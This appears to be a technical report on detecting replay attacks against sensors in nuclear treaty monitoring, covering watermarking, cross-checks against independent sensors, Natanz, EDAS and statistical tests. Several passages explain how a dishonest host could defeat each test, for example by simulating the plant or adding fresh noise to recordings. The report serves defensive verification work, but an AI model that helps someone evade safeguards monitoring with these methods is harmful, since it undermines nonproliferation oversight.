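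The controller helps to hide the replay. It calculates its commands from the recorded readings, so it repeats last month's commands, and the recording shows the plant responding to them. Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, call the residual test "completely useless" when the matrix is stable. If the matrix is unstable, the difference grows and the residuals eventually reveal the replay.

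The attacker needs no model of the plant. An abstract of this early work, in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, describes an attacker who knows only that the plant should be in a steady state.

### The random input

The remedy is to add a random number *e*ₖ, with mean zero and variance *q*, to every command. The computer knows the number and allows for it in its prediction, so the residuals in live operation are no larger than before. A recording contains the effects of the old random numbers, *e*′, and cannot contain those of the new ones. If *d* is the difference between the current prediction and the one made at the time of the recording, then

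*d*ₖ₊₁ = (*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*)*d*ₖ + *B*(*e*ₖ − *e*′ₖ)

The difference no longer dies away, because every reading brings a new mismatch.

In a simple example, a pump keeps a tank's level, measured in centimetres, near a target. *A*, *B* and *C* all equal 1, so the level stays where it is until something changes it, a command of 1 raises it by 1 centimetre, and the sensor reads it directly. The disturbance and the measurement noise each have a variance of 1. The control cost is the average of the squared level error plus the squared command, each with a weight of 1.

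The variance of the prediction error, *P*, satisfies *P*² = *P* + 1, so *P* = 1.618. The Kalman gain is *K* = *P*/(*P* + 1) = 0.618. The same equation gives *L* = −0.618, because the cost weights equal the noise variances. The stability term is therefore

(1 − 0.618)(1 − 0.618) = 0.146

Without a random input, only 0.3 per cent of the initial mismatch remains after three readings, so the attacker only has to avoid detection in the first moments after switching to the recording.

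The residual has a variance of *P* + 1 = 2.618 in normal operation. The test statistic is the squared residual divided by 2.618, which averages 1. Under replay with the random input, the formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues gives an average of

1 + 2*q* / [2.618 × (1 − 0.146²)] = 1 + 0.78*q*

The factor of 2 comes from two mismatches. The recording shows old random inputs that the prediction leaves out, and it lacks the new ones that the prediction includes.

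Without the random input, the control cost is 2.236. The random input adds 2.618*q*, of which *q* comes from the extra pump movements and 1.618*q* from the level errors they cause and the commands that correct them. A formula in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018), derived differently, gives the same total.

With *q* = 0.6, the average test statistic under replay is 1.47. The control cost rises by 1.57, or 70 per cent, to 3.81. The typical error in the tank level grows only from 1.34 to 1.58 centimetres, but typical pump commands are 72 per cent larger.

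That is a lot to give up for a weak signal. If the inspector sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of normal readings cause an alarm, only about 11 per cent of replayed readings will cause one. The test therefore has to accumulate evidence over many readings.

### How long detection takes

Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) use a running total to detect replays in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*. Each reading adds to the total if it fits a replay better than normal operation, and subtracts from it otherwise. The total never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

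Their test also uses the random numbers. In normal operation the residual is unrelated to the latest random input, because the prediction already includes that input's effect. Under replay the reading lacks that effect, so a large positive input tends to produce a negative residual. In the tank with *q* = 0.6, the correlation under replay is about −0.4.

For long intervals between false alarms, the average detection delay approaches ln(*N*)/*D*, where *N* is the average number of readings between false alarms and *D* is the average evidence that each replayed reading contributes. Suppose the tank's sensor takes one reading a minute and the inspector will accept one false alarm a year, so *N* is 525,600 and ln(*N*) is 13.2. For *q* = 0.6, *D* is 0.127, which gives a delay of about 104 readings. A running total that used only the size of the residuals would take about three times as long.

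| Variance of the random input, *q* | Average test statistic under replay | Increase in control cost | Average delay before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 1.2% | 4.8 days |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 12% | 11 hours |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 70% | 1.7 hours |
| 1 | 1.78 | 117% | 1 hour |

These delays are estimates for an idealised tank, but they suggest that an inspector who can wait can use a much weaker signal than a plant operator, who has to stop an attack before equipment breaks. A treaty inspector may have days or weeks to detect a replay, provided that it lasts that long. A host that needed only an hour to move material would go undetected about half the time with the strongest signal in the table, and usually with the weaker ones.

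The weakest signal also requires a very accurate model. Its effect on the test statistic is less than 1 per cent, which could easily be hidden by ordinary modelling errors that the calculation leaves out.

### Tests on simulated plants

Most of the published evidence comes from simulations, and Liu and colleagues end their survey by calling for tests in real systems. Naha and colleagues simulated a standard laboratory system of four connected water tanks, with the alarm threshold set to give about one false alarm per 1,000 readings. Detection became much slower when the random input raised the control cost by less than about 0.8, a level that corresponded to a variance of 0.29 at each of the two inputs. In another simulated plant, they shortened the detection delay at the same control cost by choosing the best combination of inputs to disturb.

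If a plant takes two readings to respond to a command, the detector should compare each residual with the random input from two readings earlier. Yaghooti and colleagues found that measuring too often weakens detection because each very short measurement contains more noise. Measuring too rarely also weakens it by making the control worse, so the best interval is in between. They illustrated this with a simulated four-rotor drone hovering.

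Other researchers have tried to reduce how much the random signal degrades control. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random numbers with a copy of an earlier state estimate, delayed by a random time. In a simulated temperature process, detection and control were about as good as with ordinary random noise, and possibly better. However, the method is harder to analyse, and the delayed feedback can make a stable plant unstable. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) instead designs the controller and the random signal together, using a simplified chemical plant with three tanks as its example.

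An inspector also needs to tell an attack from a broken sensor. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares two tests for this purpose. One checks the size of the residuals, and the other checks for the watermark in the readings. If both raise an alarm, the watermark is missing and an attack is likely. If only the residual test raises an alarm, the readings still respond to the watermark but the plant or sensor is behaving differently from the model, which points to a fault. This distinction would be valuable in a treaty, where a false accusation could be as damaging as a missed violation.

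Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the method to systems whose behaviour changes over time, such as vehicles. They proved that their test detects replays that continue indefinitely, but they note that this proof does not cover attacks of limited length. Every real diversion has a limited length, so an inspector also needs measurements of how long detection takes.

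### Part-time signals and learned models

Switching the random signal on only some of the time makes it disturb the process less. The survey describes a periodic schedule designed by Fang and colleagues. Under a treaty, the schedule would have to be secret, or the host could replay recordings whenever the signal was off. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses two thresholds, one for switching the signal on and one for declaring an attack. If the signal came on only after suspicious readings, it could stay off forever, because a good replay looks normal until there is a random signal to test it.

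A part-time signal still requires a model of the plant, which may be expensive to obtain and may go out of date as parts wear. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses the random signal to learn a model of the plant while it runs. The program compares each input with the readings that follow and updates both the model and the signal. It also adds extra randomness that fades over time, because the best signal for detection disturbs the plant in only one way and would not reveal its full behaviour.

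They tested the program on a simulated plant with five state variables, three sensors and two inputs, and limited the extra control cost to 10 per cent. The program learned from 10,000 readings before the attacker recorded 100 readings and replayed them. The test statistic rose well above its normal level during the replay, and closely followed the value a perfect model would have given.

The program has to learn from genuine readings. If the host feeds it false data from the first day, it will learn a false model of the plant. Inspectors could check the sensors on site during the learning period. If the program kept learning after they left, the host could falsify the readings gradually enough that the program learned to accept them as normal. An updated list of mirror responses has the same weakness.

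Recent work extends the method to more complicated systems. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to adjust the watermark in controllers for industrial machine tools. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) includes watermarks in a broader theory of secure control. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) deals with plants whose response is not proportional to the command, a case the basic theory does not cover.

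*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (November 2026) applies the idea to machines that steer by camera. A trained network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a detector checks a series of these lists to see whether the scene responds to the machine's randomised commands. This could help inspectors test a camera that watches moving equipment, but they would still need someone to move the equipment at random.

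### When the host runs the actuators

Nearly all this research assumes that the defender runs the plant and the attacker has broken into its sensors. Under a treaty, the host usually runs the plant, so an inspector who wants to add a random signal must send it through the host's control system or ask the host to add it.

The host would then see the signal and could simulate the response if it had a good model of its plant. For the tank, the simulation takes one line of arithmetic. The host's computer adds the latest command and a random disturbance to the simulated level, adds measurement noise, and sends the result to the inspector. It does not have to separate the random input from the rest of the command. The residuals and their correlation with the random signal would both look normal.

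*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* argues that the original detector can catch attackers who only eavesdrop and replay, but fails against those who also work out how the plant behaves. A treaty host already knows how the plant behaves, because it has years of operating records and may have designed the plant itself.

An inspector might not detect an imperfect simulation. If the simulated tank responded 10 per cent too weakly to each command, the variance of the immediate error would be only 1 per cent of the command's variance. The inspector's own model could easily be wrong by that much, particularly if the host supplied the data for it. Short deadlines for responding would not help much, because a computer can simulate many industrial processes faster than they run.

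The random signal would still make cheating harder. A recording alone would fail, so the host would have to build a simulator, keep it running and make it agree with every sensor the inspector reads. This would be a substantial obstacle where the process is complicated, but the method protects an honest operator against an outsider much better. The operators at Natanz wanted true readings, so they could have made better use of it than the inspectors, if their centrifuges could have tolerated the disturbance.

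Some variants put the watermark on the sensor's data instead of on the process. The sensor passes its readings through a filter with secret, changing settings, and the receiver reverses the filter. This exposes data recorded under earlier settings, and it doesn't degrade control because it leaves the process undisturbed. But Naha and colleagues warn that it may fail if the attacker can reach the signal before the sensor marks it. A signed nonce has the same weakness, so inspectors who can already use nonces would gain little from this method.

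A host may also refuse any random disturbance. It would bear the cost of extra wear, lower efficiency or spoiled product, and at a nuclear plant it would probably need its safety regulator's approval. It could also blame later breakdowns on the inspector, with or without good reason. An agreement would have to limit the size and speed of the changes, let the host cancel them in an emergency, and specify what inspectors may do if the host cancels them often.

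### Where an inspector could still use it

The method works best where the inspector controls the actuator as well as the test. Many instruments contain a small controlled process. A radiation detector, for example, may need a steady supply voltage, and changing the voltage changes the size of its pulses. If the supply is in the inspector's sealed electronics box, the inspector could vary the voltage slightly at random and check that the pulses change to match. A host replaying recorded pulses into the detector cable would have to measure the voltage and rescale every pulse in real time. The test would show that the detector was responding, but not that it was measuring the right material.

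An inspector could also ask for a change in the host's process at an unpredictable time. At a research reactor, the inspector might ask the operators to lower the power by 2 per cent for half an hour. The inspector's instruments should then show the cooling water's temperature falling at the expected rate, with the delay implied by the water's volume and flow. A host would accept an occasional request like this more easily than continuous random noise, and the operators could check that it was safe before acting.

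The time needed for that check would also let a dishonest host prepare false readings. The request would be more useful if its effects reached several instruments through different physical routes, because the host would have to falsify all their readings consistently. But if the host could feed false signals to all of those instruments, a good enough simulator would still defeat the test.

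## Comparing readings with sensors the host cannot feed

Several instruments are harder to deceive than one, but only if the host cannot feed them all. Suppose a spent-fuel store has a camera and a neutron detector, and the host recorded both on 3 March, when the neutron count rose as a crane carried a cask past the detector. If the host plays both recordings in sync on 3 June, the count will rise again just as the cask appears. An inspector who compares the two will find that they agree, because both recordings come from the same real event.

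An *independent sensor* is one whose readings the host cannot alter by the same means as the readings the inspector wants to check. For example, if the host can feed recorded pictures to the camera but cannot feed false readings to the radiation detector, the pictures will show an idle hall while the detector registers a passing cask. An independent sensor may also stand beyond the host's reach, for example in another country. Inspectors can check two sensors against each other if both respond to outside events that the host cannot schedule, such as earthquakes.

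A sensor can be independent of one attacker and not of another, as the record of Natanz shows.

### What inspectors saw at Natanz

Stuxnet hid its attacks from the plant's operators, but it had no connection to the IAEA's cameras, which were aimed at the doors rather than the machines. Warrick reports in the Washington Post story *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that the cameras recorded workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment over about six months from late 2009. Inspectors later looked at each item. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the number of centrifuges removed at 900 to 1,000.

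The IAEA's published counts barely show this. The figures below come from three of its quarterly reports on Iran, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, from November 2009, February 2010 and May 2010. Unit A26 was one of three groups of 18 cascades each, and 12 of its cascades were receiving no uranium gas.

| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges receiving gas | The 12 idle cascades of Unit A26 |
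|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | All under vacuum |
| End of January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | One under vacuum; some centrifuges disconnected in the other 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | Seven under vacuum |

Between November and May the number of machines installed fell by only 164, the size of one cascade, because Iran was bringing in new machines as it took out old ones. Counts on two dates give only the net change, but a camera at the door can show how many machines came in and how many went out.

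The trouble was even harder to see in the uranium production figures. By Iran's own estimates, output rose from about 2.7 kilograms a day in the year to October 2009 to about 3.8 kilograms a day over roughly the next two months. A diplomat cited by Warrick said the Iranians were determined that the agency's reports should show no drop. Iran knew which figure the outside world was following and worked to keep it up.

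Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) tried to work out the cause in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. Officials close to the IAEA had told the institute that up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. That is about 870 machines a year for a plant of this size, so the diplomats' figure for six months was roughly twice the highest normal rate.

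Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but not the only one. The machines in Unit A26 might have been badly made, although that would not explain why they took so long to fail. The number of cascades enriching uranium in the unit had also been falling for months, from 12 in June 2009 to 10 in August and six in November. Iran told the agency that it was replacing machines that had stood idle for several months and needed refurbishing, which is at least compatible with the published counts.

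The inspectors who examined the broken machines could not tell why they had failed, and lacked the information that would have linked the damage to the malware. Albright and colleagues reported that the IAEA did not know which frequency converters the plant used, and that Iran had never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers.

Cameras at the doors could therefore show that something unusual had happened, roughly when, and on what scale. That was more than the control room's screens showed. The operators had much the same evidence, since they were replacing the machines, but machines at Natanz normally broke often, so the operators had an innocent explanation.

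Stuxnet's makers could not reach the cameras through a centrifuge controller. Iran, as the host, had more influence over what the cameras recorded, because it controlled the building they stood in and could have kept the broken machines inside until inspectors lost interest.

### A secure copy of the operator's signal

Inspectors often cannot install a second sensor. In *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, Ross, Baldwin and colleagues list the usual obstacles, including lack of space, safety rules and inaccessible locations. Their answer was the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), the device that Sandia and Euratom tried out at Springfields.

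EDAS is a small box that sits in the cable between an operator's instrument and the operator's computer. The signal passes straight through. A listening circuit copies every byte, and a small computer timestamps, signs and encrypts the copy and sends it to the inspector. The circuit can receive from the operator's line but not transmit to it. Under the operator's conditions, which Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues list in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, the box must never disturb the signal, even if it loses power, and the operator must be able to bypass it at any time for any reason.

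According to Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, the trial ran from March to November 2015 at a doorway where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave the fuel plant. One box copied the output of a barcode scanner that identified each cylinder, and the other copied the cylinder's weight. The boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events. Thomas and colleagues compared the copies with the operator's records and found that both boxes had copied everything accurately.

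That result shows that the boxes copied the weights accurately, but it can't show that the weights were true, because the boxes' data were compared with the operator's own records. If the host had fed last month's weights into the cable ahead of the box, the operator's and inspector's computers would have received the same false figures, and the match would still have been 100 per cent.

At Springfields the host would have had an opportunity to do this. The scale sent readings continuously to a weighing terminal, and the box was connected to the terminal's output, at a point the operator had agreed to. The terminal passed on a weight only when the plant's own system requested one. The inspector therefore received only weights the operator had requested, and had no protected record of what happened between the scale and the terminal. Ross and colleagues had recommended connecting as close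 to the sensor as possible and protecting the cable between the sensor and the connection with tamper-indicating conduit.

*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) also describes faults that the trial exposed in the box itself. The box's clock reset whenever it lost power. The box could not detect when the operator's cable was disconnected, so if the operator had bypassed it, its record would have been empty, just as if nothing had passed through the doorway. It also needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its keys. The next version had a battery, a clock accurate to five parts per million (under three minutes a year), a check for disconnected cables, and a circuit that destroys the key about 50 millionths of a second after it detects tampering.

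A copy of the weight records that the host's staff use is still useful to the inspector. Once the same barcodes reappear, the inspector can subtract one weight from another, estimate how much uranium the plant is processing, and work out which cylinders are inside. A host that wants to falsify the copy has to put false figures into its staff's own records and keep them consistent for months.

The IAEA also makes limited use of operators' data. Tolk and Zendel write that it may use readings from equipment it does not trust as additional information, to check for consistency with its own. At Natanz it used the operator's load cells, which weigh the cylinders, after calibrating the cells independently. Calibration with a known weight shows that a scale is accurate on that day, but not that a reading sent a month later is live.

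### Earthquakes as a shared signal

Inspectors can check a seismic station for free by comparing its readings with earthquakes recorded by other stations. About 1,500 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur in a typical year, or about four a day, and sensitive stations all over the world record many of them. The fastest waves take about six minutes to travel 3,300 kilometres and about ten minutes to travel 6,700. Once several stations have located an earthquake, anyone can calculate when its waves should have reached another station, usually to within a few seconds.

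A host that replays last month's data from a seismic station on its territory will be caught because the recording lacks today's earthquakes and contains last month's, which no other station is now recording. The host cannot schedule earthquakes to match its recording or alter the data from stations in other countries.

A short replay is harder to catch. To hide an underground explosion, the host might replace only a few minutes of live data with recorded background noise. Earthquakes occur six hours apart on average, so there would probably be none in that time. But if the explosion was large enough for stations elsewhere to detect, analysts could use their data to calculate when its waves should have reached the host's station, and a quiet record at that moment would be evidence of tampering. If only the host's station could have detected the explosion, data from the other stations would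 not reveal the replay.

The host could also put its own seismometer next to the treaty's and add the live earthquake waves to an old recording. The network therefore needs its signatures and tamper protection as well as this comparison.

Other sensors also pick up outside events. Rain washes radioactive decay products of radon out of the air, which raises the gamma-ray background for an hour or two. Cosmic rays produce fewer neutrons near the ground when air pressure rises. The frequency of mains electricity varies slightly, and by the same amount across a whole grid. An inspector can get rainfall and air pressure data from a weather service, and can measure mains frequency at a socket in a neighbouring country on the same grid. Comparing these data with the sensor readings would expose a host that simply played back an old recording. They are weaker checks than an earthquake, because their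 effects may be lost in the signal from the monitored material, and a host that measures them can add them to a recording fairly easily.

### A correlation test

Most shared signals are faint, so the inspector needs a statistical test. The ground trembles constantly because of ocean waves, and a storm at sea makes it tremble harder at many stations at once. Suppose the inspector compares the hourly strength of this tremor at the host's station and at one across the border. Local wind and machinery affect each station separately, so the true correlation is only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

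For a replayed series the expected correlation is zero, since last month's storms have nothing to do with this month's. The inspector calculates the correlation *r* from *n* pairs of readings and converts it to a quantity whose random error is nearly the same whatever the true correlation is:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

If the pairs are independent of one another, the standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3). A correlation of 0.3 gives *z* = 0.310, and 200 pairs give a standard error of 0.071. A stale series should therefore fall about 4.3 standard errors below what the inspector expects.

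If the inspector raises an alarm when *z* is more than three standard errors too low, the test will catch about 91 per cent of replays. An honest host will trigger a false alarm in about one test in 740, or about once in 17 years, since each test covers 200 hours.

Hourly tremor readings are not independent, however. A storm lasts for days, and each hour looks much like the one before. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 at both stations, and fades at a steady rate over longer gaps, the number of independent pairs is roughly

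*n*ₑ = *n* (1 − 0.9 × 0.9)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.105*n*

The 200 pairs then carry only as much information as about 21 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.236, and a stale series falls just 1.3 standard errors below its expected value. With the alarm still set at three standard errors, the test would catch about 5 per cent of replays. Taking readings every minute would not help much, because the storm would last just as long. The inspector would need about 1,900 hourly pairs to recover the original performance, and collecting them would take 11 weeks instead of eight days.

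An inspector who overlooked this and kept the old alarm level would get even worse results. The correlation between two stations sending genuine readings would vary much more than the inspector expected, so nearly one test in five, or about eight a year, would raise a false alarm.

Daily patterns can also hide a replay. If road traffic makes both stations noisier by day, a recording from any other weekday, started at the right hour, will still correlate with the station across the border. The inspector has to subtract the usual daily pattern first and compare what remains. If both stations belonged to the host, it could replay recordings made at the same time at each, and the correlation would be the expected 0.3.

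### Three channels and one cabinet

Suppose an inspector has three monitoring channels at a site, and reviewers put the host's chances of faking each one undetected at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If success with one has no bearing on the others, the host's chance of faking all three is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315

or about 0.32. None of the three is good, but together they would stop the host about two times in three. The first contributes very little. Without it the figure would be 0.35.

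Now suppose that the cables of all three run through one cabinet, and that there is a 0.6 chance the cabinet has a flaw that would let the host feed every channel through it unnoticed. If the flaw exists the host succeeds, and if not it has to fake the channels one by one. Its chance is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.315 = 0.73

The inspector might add a fourth channel as good as the best of the three. If its cable also runs through the cabinet, the host's chance of faking them all falls only to 0.66. Moving the best existing channel out of the cabinet instead lowers that chance to 0.43, because the host then has a 0.85 chance of faking the two channels that remain and a 0.5 chance of faking the one outside.

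Nobody can measure these chances for a real treaty instrument, so reviewers have to judge them, and they may be badly wrong about a flaw they have not found. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a host would succeed. Here, a new cable route helps more than a new sensor.

### Choosing a second sensor

A cabinet is only one of the things that two sensors can share.

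| What the sensors share | How the host could exploit it | A better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | One hidden neutron source raises the count in two neutron detectors | A neutron detector and a camera, or a neutron detector and a scale |
| Power supply | Cutting the mains stops both, and the host can blame a fault | A battery inside each enclosure |
| Cable route | One splice or one opened cabinet gives access to both | Separate routes, with each sensor signing its own data |
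| Maker | The same hidden alteration works in both | Different makers, chips and software |
| Custodian | One dishonest or careless person can expose both keys | Different people or agencies holding the keys and records |

The physical principle usually deserves the most attention, because the host can falsify what a sensor measures without touching its power, cables or keys. A photograph placed in front of a camera does not affect a neutron detector, so to fool both, the host needs two kinds of false evidence and has to synchronize them.

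Two sensors can check each other only if the same event affects both, so a good pair responds to the same movement of material by different means. A thermometer in one room and a door seal in another are independent, but comparing them would probably never expose a replay. As sensors become more different, their readings usually become less closely related, and the inspector has to collect data for longer.

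Sensors that look independent on paper may also be linked. Two makers may buy the same chip or use the same software library, and two agencies may send their equipment to the same repair shop. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, a host that can silence the motion sensor can also keep the camera from recording.

The host has least control over sensors outside its territory. When Iran refused inspectors access to its heavy-water plant at Arak, the IAEA monitored the plant by satellite. The plant seemed idle in November 2009 and running again the following February. The agency warned that such images show only what was happening when they were taken. A host that knows when a satellite will pass can arrange what the images show, so they work best alongside an instrument on the ground that measures continuously.

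### When honest sensors disagree

Sensors often disagree even when nobody is cheating. One clock may be slow, one detector may have drifted, or the two may measure slightly different things. The version of EDAS tested at Springfields had a clock that reset after every power cut, so the same weighing could have appeared under two different times.

Natanz provides a larger example. From 23 November 2009 to 29 January 2010, the load cells showed 2,516 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride going into the cascades and 2,257 kilograms coming out, a difference of just over a tenth. The IAEA attributed this mainly to material still in the plant's cold traps, vessels that freeze the gas, and found the difference compatible with the plant's design. By 1 May the total going in had reached 6,436 kilograms and the difference had shrunk to 70 kilograms, or about 1 per cent, presumably because the operators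 had emptied some of the traps.

An inspector who had accused Iran in January would probably have been wrong. But a host that removed material and returned it before May could have produced the same two gaps. To distinguish the two cases, inspectors need to measure what is in the traps or have seals and cameras on every exit.

Settling a disagreement can take a long time. After checking the plant's stock in November 2009, the IAEA found that its measurement of the enrichment level differed from the operator's, and it told Iran in April 2010. Iran replied in August that it had underestimated how much material was held up in the plant, according to the IAEA's September 2010 report. The IAEA did not report that the overall balance was within the normal uncertainties for such a plant until November 2010, a year after the check.

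The parties can have much of this argument before monitoring begins. They can run the two instruments side by side for a few weeks with inspectors present, if possible through a maintenance stop and a power cut, and record how much the readings normally differ. They can then agree on a tolerance, on how soon the host must explain a larger difference, and on when inspectors may come to test both instruments against a known source or weight. If the two instruments continue to disagree, a third independent sensor helps show which one is wrong.

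The tolerance also limits what the comparison can detect. If it allows two working scales to differ by 1 per cent, a host can take 1 per cent of every cylinder without raising an alarm. One such theft would look like measurement error, but over many cylinders the thefts would all shift the difference in the same direction, whereas errors should fall on both sides of zero. Inspectors therefore need to keep a running total of the differences, including those too small to investigate individually.

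## Looking for replay in the data, by statistics and machine learning

An inspector can also look for replay in the readings themselves. This needs no new equipment and no permission from the host, and inspectors can run new tests on records that are years old. But replayed readings are real ones from a normal day. Most anomaly-detection software learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when readings differ, so it does not flag a recording of normal operation. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, note that replayed data pass validity checks because they are valid historical data. Mo and Sinopoli make the same point precisely by proving that residual tests fail.

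A useful test therefore has to check more than whether the readings look plausible. An inspector can search for readings that repeat earlier ones, check whether the readings fit their date, or look for events that should be in the record.

### Exact repeats

A sensor's random noise should never repeat for long, so a repeated stretch in the archive suggests copying. A single repeated value proves nothing, however. Suppose a neutron counter averages 24,720 counts a minute. Because radioactive decay is random, the counts scatter by about the square root of their average, here 157. Two independent readings will be equal about once in 557 comparisons. A year of one-minute readings contains about 138 billion pairs, so roughly 250 million of them will match by chance. Two matching runs of five consecutive readings would occur by chance in only about one year in 390, so finding them would be strong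 evidence of copying.

This search would have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop within a minute, if the pressure readings had enough digits to show their noise. A sensor that rounds heavily will often repeat genuine readings, and a door contact may report "closed" for a year. Designers can make the search more useful by storing more digits than the measurement needs, because the last digits contain most of the noise.

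A host can defeat a search for exact repeats by changing the last digit of each reading, so the inspector also needs to look for near matches. A *matrix profile* does this by comparing each stretch of a record with every other stretch and storing the distance to the closest one. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, describe earlier work by Gargoum and colleagues that combined this method with a neural network to tell replayed readings from normal ones. They object that it seems to handle only one signal at a time and that comparing new data with the whole past takes a lot of computing. A treaty inspector can often wait overnight for the answer, so computing time matters less than it would to a reactor operator.

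### Noise that matches too well

Near matches are easiest to judge where physics fixes the size of the noise, as it does for radiation counts. A gamma-ray detector sorts its detections by energy into channels, and the counts in all the channels make up a spectrum. To compare two spectra of 1,024 channels, with counts *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ in channel *i*, the inspector can calculate the reduced chi-squared:

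*χ*²/1024 = (1/1024) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²/(*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

The variance of a random count equals its average, so the difference between two independent counts has a variance of about *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. If every channel holds at least a few dozen counts, each term in the sum averages about 1, so the final result also averages about 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/1024), or 0.044.

The table shows what happens when each channel averages 100 counts and the inspector compares a new spectrum with an old one.

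| What the host presents | Typical difference per channel | Reduced chi-squared | Standard deviations below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine new spectrum | 14 counts | About 1 | 0 |
| An exact copy of the old spectrum | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| A copy with fresh counting noise | 10 counts | About 0.5 | 11 |
| Readings drawn afresh from the true average | 14 counts | About 1 | 0 |

If a host used one recorded spectrum to set the rates of a random pulse generator, the copy would have fresh counting noise but would also contain the noise in the recording. A channel with a true average of 100 counts that happened to record 112 in March would average 112 in the copy. When the inspector subtracts the March spectrum from the copy, the March noise cancels, leaving only half the variance expected from two independent spectra.

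The test works on large archives. A year of hourly spectra makes 38 million pairs. An alarm threshold of 0.7 is nearly seven standard deviations below the value expected for genuine spectra, so it would almost never cause a false alarm even over that many comparisons, yet would catch practically every copy of either kind. Drift in the detector would not hide a copy, because the copy has the same drift as its original. The inspector has to set this lower limit deliberately, because chi-squared tests normally raise an alarm only when two spectra differ too much.

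A host that knows the true average count in every channel can draw new random counts around it and pass the test. In practice, the host has to estimate the averages from recordings, which the inspector may be able to detect if there are only a few. If the host bases the false spectrum on one recording and the inspector compares it with that recording, the result is 0.5. The result rises to 0.75 with two recordings and 0.95 with ten, which is only about one standard deviation below the expected value.

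The inspector can recover some of the lost sensitivity by averaging too. If the host based a hundred synthetic spectra on the average of a hundred recorded ones, comparing the averages of the two sets would give 0.5 again. This works only if the inspector picks roughly the same recordings as the host did, and a host that understood the test could adjust its average to pass. Noise tests therefore detect copies well but often miss well-made synthetic readings.

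### Readings that do not fit the date

Temperature, daylight and working hours give many sensors' readings a daily cycle. Suppose the neutron counter's rate rises and falls by a quarter of a per cent each day, or 62 counts a minute. One day of readings is enough to measure that swing to within about 6 counts a minute, so the lack of a daily cycle would reveal a short loop of recorded data. A host can avoid this by replaying whole days from the same season, starting at the right hour.

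Radioactive decay is harder to match by choosing a date, because a source never returns to its earlier strength. Californium-252, a common neutron source, has a half-life of 2.6 years. If a host recorded the counter on 3 March and replayed the readings on 3 June, a californium source should by then be 6 per cent weaker, a difference of about 1,600 counts a minute. That is ten times the random scatter, so a single reading would reveal the replay. Caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, would lose only 0.6 per cent over the same period. An hour of readings could reveal that loss if the detector's response stayed stable to within a few tenths of a per cent.

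The materials that inspectors care about most decay far too slowly for this test, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of 700 million. An inspector can put a small californium source inside the sealed enclosure, so that every reading contains a known, shrinking contribution. This catches a host that plays back old data unchanged. But a host feeding recorded pulses into the detector cable could imitate a 6 per cent decline by dropping a random 6 per cent of the source's pulses, if it could tell them from the others. It could also build the decay into synthetic readings.

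Inspectors can also check the record for known events. If the host declares that a cask left the store at 14:00 on 3 June, the detector beside the door should have registered it. A reactor that refuels several times a day should produce a burst of readings each time, and the number of bursts should be consistent with the power it generated. The record should also show the inspectors' own visits to the hall. A replayed recording may also show events that didn't happen, such as a visit by a technician who was on holiday that day.

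The host also knows about most of these events, and it writes the declarations. It could stop the replay for a declared shipment and resume it afterwards, though every switch between live and recorded data risks leaving a jump in the readings. An event that the inspector causes without warning is a better test, but then the inspector is issuing a challenge, not just reviewing data.

### Replayed signals from Purdue's reactor

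Machine learning can check many signals against each other at once. Researchers at Purdue University have tried this on data from PUR-1, their 10-kilowatt research reactor. Its controls are fully digital, so its signals are easy to record and falsify.

Vasili and colleagues simulated an attacker who hides an emergency shutdown. They took 20 seconds of steady readings from before the shutdown and repeated them five times to cover the 100 seconds after an operator pressed the shutdown button. In the first test they falsified only the neutron count. They then added the power, the neutron flux and the positions of the three control rods, one at a time, until six of the nine signals were false.

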